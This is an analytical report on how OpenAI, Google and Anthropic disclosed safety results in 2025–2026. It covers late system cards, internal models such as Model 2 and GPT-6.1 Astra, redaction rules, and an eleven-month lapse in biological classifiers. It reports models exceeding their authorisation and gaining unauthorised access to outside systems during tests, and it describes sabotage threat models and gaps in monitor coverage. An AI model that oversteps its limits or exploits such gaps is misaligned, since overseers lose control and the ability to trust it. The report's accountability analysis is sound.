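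OpenAI's reasoning is known mainly from earlier releases. OpenAI said that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to the o3 card. In its GPT-5 card, as a reader quoted it to Mahajan, OpenAI called the results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said it had not repeated the safety evaluations. This argument is partly sound, because if testers have pushed a model as hard as a determined attacker could, including by running it many times and choosing the best answer, their results already cover much of what a Pro version adds.

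But in the same GPT-5 card, OpenAI made an exception for biology. It tested the Pro version separately there because extra computing power can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was close to the High threshold. By this logic, the ordinary model's results can stand in for the Pro version's only if the ordinary model is far enough below the next threshold. For GPT-5.4 Pro, readers would need to know how close GPT-5.4 Thinking was to each threshold it had not reached, and whether OpenAI had checked how much the extra computing power raised its scores.

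Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in the case of o3-pro that a system card is supposed to describe the whole system and not only the model inside it. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, he said, it "should just say that". xAI took a small step in this direction in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It tells readers in the introduction that it can deploy the model in two modes, so they at least know that there is more than one configuration to ask about.

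Google had a similar dispute in early 2026, when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult scientific and technical problems. It released the upgrade to subscribers on its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and Google published no safety results with it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro aces benchmarks, I suppose*, a review of Google's next model, reports second-hand that Google did not think the increased capability triggered the framework's requirements, but that it had done additional safety testing and would share the results shortly.

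Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), dated 19 February in the company's list, reported the results. The upgraded Deep Think turned out to be a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. This weakens any defence based on the underlying model, because Google had not yet published that model's card when subscribers began using Deep Think.

The card partly supports Google's view of the risk. Deep Think showed no greater cyber capability than the ordinary version, even with a lot of computing power, and did considerably worse once Google took the cost into account. But on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently, the model in Deep Think mode succeeded almost every time. In one AI research task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google found that the model's performance in both areas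 stayed below the alert thresholds. For more detail, Google refers readers to the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from November 2025 and so cannot describe tests of the newer model.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that the critics of the Deep Think release had missed the real problem. He argued that anyone willing to pay can build software that makes an existing model think longer, so stronger capabilities than Deep Think's were already available. He proposed that companies test each model with a large budget, such as $1,000 per problem, when they first release it. A later product that used the same model at the same expense would then need little new testing. *Gemini 3.1 Pro aces benchmarks, I suppose* replies that Google still had a duty to test. If Google's added software was no better than what users could build, Google should have tested the original model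 with such software. If it was better, the new version needed its own tests.

Google's earlier test results support testing these modes separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only the alert threshold for cyber attacks, whereas Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also met the one for weapons. The two systems may have differed in more than thinking time, but a reader who relied on the 2.5 Pro results to judge Deep Think would have missed the more serious finding.

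Reusing another model's test results is safer when the new model is weaker than the one Google tested. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that the company relied on the framework results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable and Pro had not reached any critical level. This reasoning doesn't apply to a stronger version. It is also less convincing when readers have to follow references through several documents. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* for known limitations, which in turn refers them to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

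### Limited access

If Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon first appeared on 13 October 2026, together with the safety post by Dragan and Popa, it came 13 days after selected cyber defenders began to get access. This probably doesn't count as a late report, because the White House promise concerns public releases and a programme for chosen partners isn't a public release. The Indian Express reported at the launch that paying customers would get the model only later. A small release also exposes fewer people to the risk, and early testers can find faults before the company writes its report. But the partners received the model because it was unusually good at finding security flaws, and they too had reason to want the test results before connecting it to their systems. Google could have given them the results privately.

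### When "experimental" and "not frontier" are good defences

Neither company's framework exempts a model from publication because it is "experimental", and Google's framework did not require publication anyway. The April 2026 version includes an exemption from full assessment and gives a few trusted testers as an example. That exemption might apply to Argon's first partners, but it would not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google offered that model through its public developer tools and was promoting it to American college students within weeks.

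Calling a model "experimental" is a somewhat stronger defense under OpenAI's framework, but only because OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" without defining the term, so it could argue that a small trial is not major. The White House text leaves less room for that argument, since an experimental model that anyone can use is still a public release. Google's footnote that Gemini 2.0 Pro was "experimental" therefore explains why the model has no card, but it would excuse Google only if the model was not powerful enough for the promise to cover.

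The defence that a model is not "frontier" has better support in the texts. The White House commitments and OpenAI's April 2025 announcement cover only models at or beyond the frontier, so neither clearly required a report on GPT-4.1 if it was weaker overall than OpenAI's reasoning models. Google could not have used this defence so easily for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", although in its own table Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on one of the main programming tests, 70.3% to 63.8%. OpenAI would also struggle to use this defence for GPT-5.4 Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*, that model is an enhanced version of what OpenAI called its "most capable and efficient frontier model for professional work".

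Even where the defence works, it applies more to publication than to testing. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires testing if a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. A model that is weaker overall could meet this condition if it were unusually good at, say, finding software flaws, while a stronger version might not meet it. GPT-5.4 Thinking already had safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. If those safeguards also covered GPT-5.4 Pro, the framework would have required a new cybersecurity assessment only if Pro could plausibly reach Critical. OpenAI may have concluded that it could not, but it did not publish such a conclusion.

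| Release | Public access | What the company published, and when | Type of failure | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card, weeks later | Late | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | Late March 2025 | Card after 22 days; framework results within 45 days; longer report after about three months | Late, and at first without the relevant results | "Experimental", later a "preview" |
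| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No safety report | None published | "Not a frontier model" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second version | 6 May 2025 | Updated card after 3 days, with some new cyber results | Slightly late | March results covered the other risks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card the same day | On time | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | No card of its own | None published | Same underlying model (given for o3-pro) |
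| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | Early 2026 | Summary results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 19 February | Late, with few details | Framework requirements did not apply |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Card the same day | On time | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Card the same day, for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | Without the relevant results | Same underlying model (given for o3-pro) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected partners only, from 30 September 2026 | Safety post and latest card update after 13 days; full report in October | Late only if partner access counts as release | Gradual release while improving safeguards |

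## Models tested but used only internally or never released

A promise to publish test results at release never takes effect if the developer doesn't release the model. This happened with some of the most capable models of 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and Anthropic used a model it calls Model 2 heavily in its own work, with no plans to sell access to it.

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a written rule for when an internal model must appear in a public report. OpenAI has promised to publish results for "major deployments" but does not say whether these include internal use. Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal deployments under its framework, but has not promised to publish the outcome.

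### Anthropic's rule for internal models

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if staff were using the model on the report's coverage date and the company has determined by the day of publication that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. The word "significantly" leaves much to Anthropic's judgement, but the company will always include a model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a model that carries out most of a research project while an employee checks on it twice a day.

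Anthropic may also voluntarily include other models in a Risk Report without taking on further duties. A model's inclusion therefore does not prove that Anthropic considers it unusually risky.

The separate 30-day rule is harder to trigger because Anthropic compares the model with those in its system cards as well as those in earlier Risk Reports. A new internal model can easily pass a comparison with the Risk Report models alone but fail this broader one, in which case the public learns about it only when the next Risk Report comes out.

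### The first dispute, over Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy, published its first Risk Report, and began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company. The most capable model in the Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6, so the report left out the new model, which Anthropic later described as "significantly more capable". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published an analysis of its misalignment risks on 7 April, after staff had been using it for 42 days.

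*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, examines whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. Version 3.0 applied the rule to internal models that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". If Anthropic determined on the first day that Mythos Preview was such a model, its analysis was due in late March. If it determined this on 8 March or later, publishing on 7 April was soon enough. If it never determined this, the 30-day period never began.

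Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", which can support either side. The rule arguably applied if "significant" describes the increase in risk, especially since Anthropic thought the model could significantly affect its earlier risk assessment, but arguably not if the word describes the absolute level of risk. When the critic put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, its response was that there was a strong case that the rule applied, but the critic was less sure and called it "iffy".

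The post makes a firmer complaint about a different rule, which it says Anthropic probably broke. Version 3.0 also required an analysis when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic treated its announcement of 7 April as the public deployment, although it was giving access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find security flaws. But many of its launch partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had already been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks". If giving access to about 40 additional organisations counted as public deployment, it is hard to see why giving access to some of the largest technology companies did not.

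The critic also argued that Anthropic should have to decide whether an internal model is covered before staff start using it, because the danger of sabotage begins with internal use. In the corresponding section of version 3.4, the company still neither sets a deadline for that decision nor defines public deployment.

### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest the 30-day limit allowed. Anthropic could therefore have waited until the next report, up to seven months later, to cover a model that staff began using on 16 July.

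The 186-page report discusses two models that Anthropic had not released, called Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely inside or outside the company.

Model 2 matters more because staff were already relying on it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It described Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and slightly more capable overall, as quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's explanation of the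 report.

Anthropic also reported that, on its version of an index combining many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. The gap was larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, so the scores understate how many of the original problems these models can solve.

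These two results give different impressions of Model 2. thezvi guessed that the index was too low because Anthropic had not trained the model in a broad range of skills. If so, a model's general score may be a poor guide to its importance inside an AI company, where its ability to speed up research matters more. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

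The report also describes how Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before letting staff use it and, as a precaution, began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one behind a Risk Report and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model, saved during training. thezvi was pleased that Anthropic holds these reviews but questioned the order, on the grounds that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the thorough assessment should come before staff use the model widely.

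Anthropic disclosed less about why it was keeping the model internal. In the report, it wrote that "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally", which leaves open a later release. It told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. thezvi could think of several other good reasons, such as the model being highly specialised or Anthropic worrying about helping others to move faster.

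Anthropic discussed two unreleased models in the report, but told Axios it had trained and evaluated "many". The others may have been weak, short-lived or nearly identical to models it had already analysed, but outsiders cannot tell which, or how close any came to qualifying.

It is also unclear how much of this Anthropic had to disclose. It probably had to include Model 2 in the August report, because the comparison was with the models in February's report, the strongest of which was Opus 4.6. The 30-day rule probably did not apply, since Anthropic had published an analysis of Mythos Preview in April and Model 2 was a modest step beyond the Mythos models. The public therefore learned about Model 2 because a scheduled report was due, at least 30 days after staff began using the model and perhaps considerably later. thezvi, who had expected little from Risk Reports, wrote that he had been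 wrong and that Anthropic had revealed a lot it did not have to, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### OpenAI: a paused model and a shelved one

OpenAI has twice told the public about a model that was in internal use or under test, with very different timing. In July 2026, it published an account of a long-horizon model, meant to work on a task for a long time with little supervision. By the time OpenAI told the public, it had already paused and restored internal use of the model.

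OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clearly require it to publish its account sooner. A pause is not a deployment, and OpenAI could argue that resuming internal use was not a "major" one. The account was useful for understanding how the company handles such a problem, but it came too late for outsiders to question whether the model was ready to be used again.

OpenAI acted much faster the following month, giving its early warning about Astra one day after reaching its conclusion. No publication duty required this warning either, so the difference in timing was OpenAI's choice.

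GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the release after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it was holding the model back.

The public knows about these tests mainly from descriptions of this kind, not from published results. A description can explain the decision in general terms, but it does not show how often the model overstepped its limits, how serious the cases were, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, did any better on the same tests. That comparison would matter most to those customers. A system card would normally answer such questions, but OpenAI is required to publish one only when it launches a model.

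This has an odd effect on incentives, because OpenAI avoided a duty to publish by making the more cautious decision. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite the results, it would have had to publish its capability evaluations and its reasoning. Few people would want to punish a company for holding back a risky model, but the results that lead a company to cancel a launch are also some of its most informative.

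### The Gemini test of May 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model under test entered the systems of outside companies. Google confirmed this roughly four months later, in September, after a newspaper reported it. The delay is the longest among the cases here, and this is the only case in which the developer's confirmation followed a newspaper report.

Nothing shows that Google's Frontier Safety Framework required this test. It may have been an evaluation triggered by the framework, or ordinary research or product testing. Even if the framework did require the test, it did not require Google to publish the result. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether Google follows its framework, but it better shows how much can happen during testing without leading to any public document.

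Anthropic had a similar problem at about the same time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them internet access. One of the incidents involved an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

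The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar set out the sequence in a letter to the company. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and disclosed the incidents a week later. The office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

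A long gap between a test and its disclosure does not prove that a company was hiding something. Anthropic did not discover the incidents until July, so it could not have published them in May. It disclosed them within about a week of discovering them, which is a better record than the three-month gap suggests. For Google, the equivalent period would start on the day it learned that its model had entered the other companies' systems. A rule that requires publication within a certain time of a determination does not help if nobody has looked at the evidence.

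| Case | Test, determination or internal use | When the public learned | Interval | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Announcement of limited outside access |
| Model 2 | In internal use by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days | Scheduled Risk Report |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Internal use paused, then restored | July 2026 | After both decisions | OpenAI's own account |
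| GPT-6 Astra, before release | Determination on 6 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 1 day | OpenAI's own announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before the planned October release | 28 September 2026 | Unclear | Newspaper report |
| Claude test incidents | Earliest in April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | About three months, or 7 days from the start of the review | Review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
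| Gemini test incident | May 2026 | September 2026 | About four months | Newspaper report |

### Rivals, attackers and the risks of internal use

Competitors can try a released model, but they may not know an unreleased one exists. Axios quoted an AI analyst, ChrisGPT, who thought that if Anthropic did not pause internally while others slowed down, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). A rival that shares this view has a reason to hurry after reading about Model 2. Publication could therefore add to the competitive pressure that Anthropic cites as a reason not to pause alone.

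The worry about misuse is weaker for an internal model than for a public one. Someone who reads that an internal model is good at designing pathogens would have to steal it or bribe an employee before they could use it. Details of the company's defences would help them do that. In the August report, Anthropic described how it monitors its staff's use of its models, including the share of activity it checks. According to thezvi, researchers manually review about 50 of the most worrying cases a week, and Anthropic admits that some activity goes unmonitored and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict which. A disloyal employee could learn from these details, as could a later model whose training data included the report.

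In its April analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it had redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. This example supports publishing a redacted report more than it supports publishing nothing.

However, a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. METR argued this in a January 2025 post, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", and criticised reliance on testing before release. The main scenario in Anthropic's August report is sabotage by a model with broad access inside an organisation, which would not require the model to have customers. One of the eight ways this could happen is that a model poisons the training data of its successors. Since Anthropic used Model 2 to generate data and write code, a flaw in an unreleased model could in principle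 end up in a released one.

Anthropic considers such a catastrophe unlikely, though in August it raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. There is also evidence of more ordinary lapses in settings that customers never see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had not run its biological weapons classifiers on its contractors' conversations with its models. The public learned of this from the same Risk Report, about four months after the lapse ended. A system card for a particular launch would be unlikely to have room or reason to mention it.

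Outside assessments can partly make up for the lack of a rule like Anthropic's at other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Some laws require companies to report on internal use to governments confidentially. These reports protect commercial secrets even better than outside assessments do, but they do less for accountability.

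Model 2 suggests that disclosing some information about an unreleased model does its developer little harm. Anthropic disclosed that the model existed, roughly how good it was, what staff used it for and how the company had approved its use, without naming it or explaining how to build it. Competitors learned that Anthropic had a model slightly better than Mythos 5, which they could probably have guessed. OpenAI could publish a similar account of GPT-6.1 Astra, including how often it exceeded its authority and a comparison with the model already on sale.

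Timing is a harder problem, because most of the danger from internal use arises during that use. A short delay is reasonable if a company has just found a weakness and needs to fix it before thieves learn about it. That reason no longer applies once the company has fixed the weakness and resumed using the model, as OpenAI had done with its long-horizon model before it published anything.

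## What summaries and redactions leave out

A published account of a model does little for accountability if readers have to take its conclusion on trust. To check a determination, an outsider needs six things:

- the capability threshold, worded so that a test could show whether a model had reached it
- the test, including what the tasks were and who or what graded them
- how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model, such as which tools it had, how many attempts it got and whether they had switched off its refusals
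- the score that would have counted as reaching the threshold, fixed before the test
- the score the model got, with a comparison such as an expert's score
- the reasoning that led from the score to the decision

Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60 of 100 virology questions correctly. That result is reassuring if the company had set its danger threshold at 80, but alarming if it had set it at 50. If the model refused to answer 30 of the questions, it got 60 of the other 70 right, or 86%, and the reported score greatly understates how much help an attacker who got past the refusals could get.

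Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report provides several of these items for automated research. Anthropic describes the threshold as automated research doubling the pace of AI progress. Part of its evidence is Model 2's score of 62.8% on CoBench. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score about 85%. Readers can see how far short the model fell and ask why the mark is not lower. thezvi thought 62.8% was already "remarkably high". But outsiders cannot rerun the test, because its problems come from Anthropic's own past work.

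In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. They wrote it because reports often lacked the information third parties need to vouch for the tests' quality. Developers can use the standard as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. It includes sample passages of exemplary reporting.

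### Biological weapons in the Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model against CB-1, a threshold concerning known chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, condenses this assessment into a few lines that include only some of the six items.

| Item | In hugobowne's summary of the CB-1 finding |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Present: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
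| Test | Absent |
| Effort to draw out the capability | Absent |
| Score that would count as crossing | Absent |
| Result | In words only: the model saves "even experts substantial time" and combines knowledge from different fields |
| Reasoning | In part: threshold "likely crossed", a list of protections, and a remaining risk that is "very low but not negligible" |

The card is much longer than the summary, so it may include items missing from the summary. But a summary like this one could have satisfied the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026.

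The threshold is hard to test as worded because the definition does not specify how much help is significant. That matters less in this case because Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the threshold. Outsiders therefore most need to know whether the protections work. The summary lists more robust classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, payments to people who find flaws, and security for the model's weights, but it gives no measurement for any of these.

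Readers can challenge a company's reasoning more easily when it includes figures. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the danger from novel biological weapons in three steps in the August Risk Report. It gave a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon would then be used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a range from one in 200,000 to one in 500 per group.

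Anthropic treated one in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall danger and cited other estimates as low as one in 20,000. Both numbers fit the three steps if there are ten such groups. thezvi asked how many groups Anthropic had in mind and thought 5–20% was far too low given the history of accidents. Anthropic's overall ratings are harder to dispute this way, and thezvi doubted that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

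### How the three companies redact

Companies also leave out details deliberately. The three frameworks differ in what a company may remove and what it must tell readers.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons | Where necessary, "such as" to protect intellectual property or safety | No rule for public documents; sharing with governments is subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information |
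| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Must readers learn that something is missing? | Yes, for each redaction | No | No |
| Must they learn why? | Anthropic aims to explain briefly | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI each list reasons for redacting, but the lists rule out little because both also allow reasons that the company has not named in advance. Google DeepMind has no duty to publish, so it does not need a redaction rule.

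Anthropic has redacted some of its reports on narrower grounds. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) cites only misuse and commercial sensitivity, the two grounds the company later used for its analysis of Mythos Preview. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 cites the same two. Anthropic's technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the text removed from either report. For the pilot report, Anthropic also asked that team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

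Anthropic's August Risk Report lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to its policy since February. Anthropic now promises to tell the public about missing text. It also guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff, so some employees may have lost access to it. Employees who can read the full report are well placed to notice if it does not match what they see at work.

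A notice of redaction may tell readers little. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", without giving the appendix's subject. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers saw a version with five passages that the public version lacks. The count alone does not show how much readers are missing, since deleting five names would matter much less than deleting five arguments.

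The August report shows why a company might reasonably withhold some information. It describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude, but some weaknesses in this monitoring appear only in the unredacted version, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name certain simple ways to disable the monitoring. Later models could learn these methods if Anthropic published them.

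The public version still includes a good deal about the system's limits. For example, one monitor reads only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take in the most common coding tools. A second filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. thezvi noticed that Claude's review of the report points to something redacted in full, and thought the redacted material might be worse than what Anthropic had disclosed.

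A rule on redactions applies only to text that someone wrote and then removed, so it cannot help readers learn of a danger that the company has not noticed.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any conversations in the company's human feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

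The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging that should have sent suspicious conversations for review. Staff who checked the usual records would have found nothing wrong.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker covered by CB-1, its lower weapons threshold. It thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them, for instance as a red-teamer.

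In its May 2025 Safeguards Report, Anthropic presented the classifiers as a central part of its protection against weapons misuse. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the Risk Report did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk.

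The Mythos Preview system card is the most striking case, because it lists controls on exemptions from the classifiers among the model's protections. The flag had in effect exempted 50,000 people from those classifiers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and fixed the fault that same month, but the fix may have come before or after the announcement.

Darth Sahara reported that Anthropic discovered the gap in April 2026. The classifiers had left no alerts to consult, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62.

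Staff read all 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

This is good evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic had itself named red-teaming as a job that such a person might take, and a red-teamer's request for help with a pathogen would look like ordinary work. If 35 of the 378 conversations were malicious, a random sample of 30 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 overlooked a harmful conversation.

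Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", though not negligible, and also applied the change to its February assessment. According to Clubic, Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. Evidence of harm was not the main reason, since the review had not found an attack. thezvi thought unknown gaps were the right thing to worry about, and added that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a great many conversations.

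An outsider could hardly have noticed the gap from the published documents. The Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the company's sources of training data. A very alert reader might have asked whether the classifiers covered those people, but nothing in the card suggested that they did not. Tests of how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks would not have revealed the gap either, because they measure what a classifier blocks when it is running.

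To detect the fault, someone would have needed to know how much traffic the classifiers covered. A report could state how many exchanges the company's models handled, how many the classifiers examined, and who was exempt. A gap of 133 million between the first two numbers that the exemptions did not explain would have made the problem obvious. Anthropic already publishes similar coverage figures for the monitoring of its staff. The company would have to count the exchanges independently of the classifiers' logs, because those logs failed along with the blocking.

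Checking a report's honesty is not enough in a case like this. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of the August report before publication, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reported that the model finished in 24 minutes and found the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, though it considered one passage too reassuring. A similar review of the February report could have confirmed that staff sincerely believed the classifiers were working.

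Anthropic handled another lapse involving contractors much faster. Workers at a data-labelling vendor exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them unrestricted access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out from someone outside the company. This time it had logs, so it could also check what the workers had done.

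The August report corrected Anthropic's earlier understanding of another safeguard. Anthropic's staff and automated monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if the model has been rewarded for reasoning that looks good, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of grading during training. It found that this separation had failed repeatedly, exposing the reasoning in an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, compared with 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

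### What the scoring studies measure

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

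The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Governance includes transparency, audit and board oversight, and it had the widest gap between the best and typical scores. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have got 75%, while the median was 20%.

Vague wording caused much of the trouble. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. An outsider checking a determination would face the same problem, starting with the threshold.

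The study acknowledges that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that it assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could therefore score well on promises it later breaks. Google DeepMind could lose marks for having no duty to publish, even though it later published a 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

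The STREAM standard grades how developers report their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three model reports from the spring of 2025. These were written before the standard existed, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without a checklist to follow. A company could still score well by describing a badly designed test in full detail. The first version of the standard also focuses on tests of what models can do, so it would probably not have prompted Anthropic to state which conversations its classifiers covered.

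Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also grades what companies disclose, on many more subjects than dangerous capabilities. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquires training data, based on a passage in the Claude 4 system card that mentions paid contractors. Anthropic deserved the point, but at the time those contractors were using Claude without the biological classifiers.

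These scores all depend on what companies put in writing, so none could have revealed a fault that Anthropic had not found. A regular internal audit might have found it, since auditors routinely compare records, such as the number of exchanges handled against the number screened. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

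## Outside reviewers and what they may publish

An outside reviewer can partly stand in for the public when a company has good reason to keep its evidence confidential. The company shows the reviewer everything in confidence, and the reviewer then says publicly whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Readers still can't check the evidence themselves, but they no longer have to rely only on the word of the company that wants to use or sell the model.

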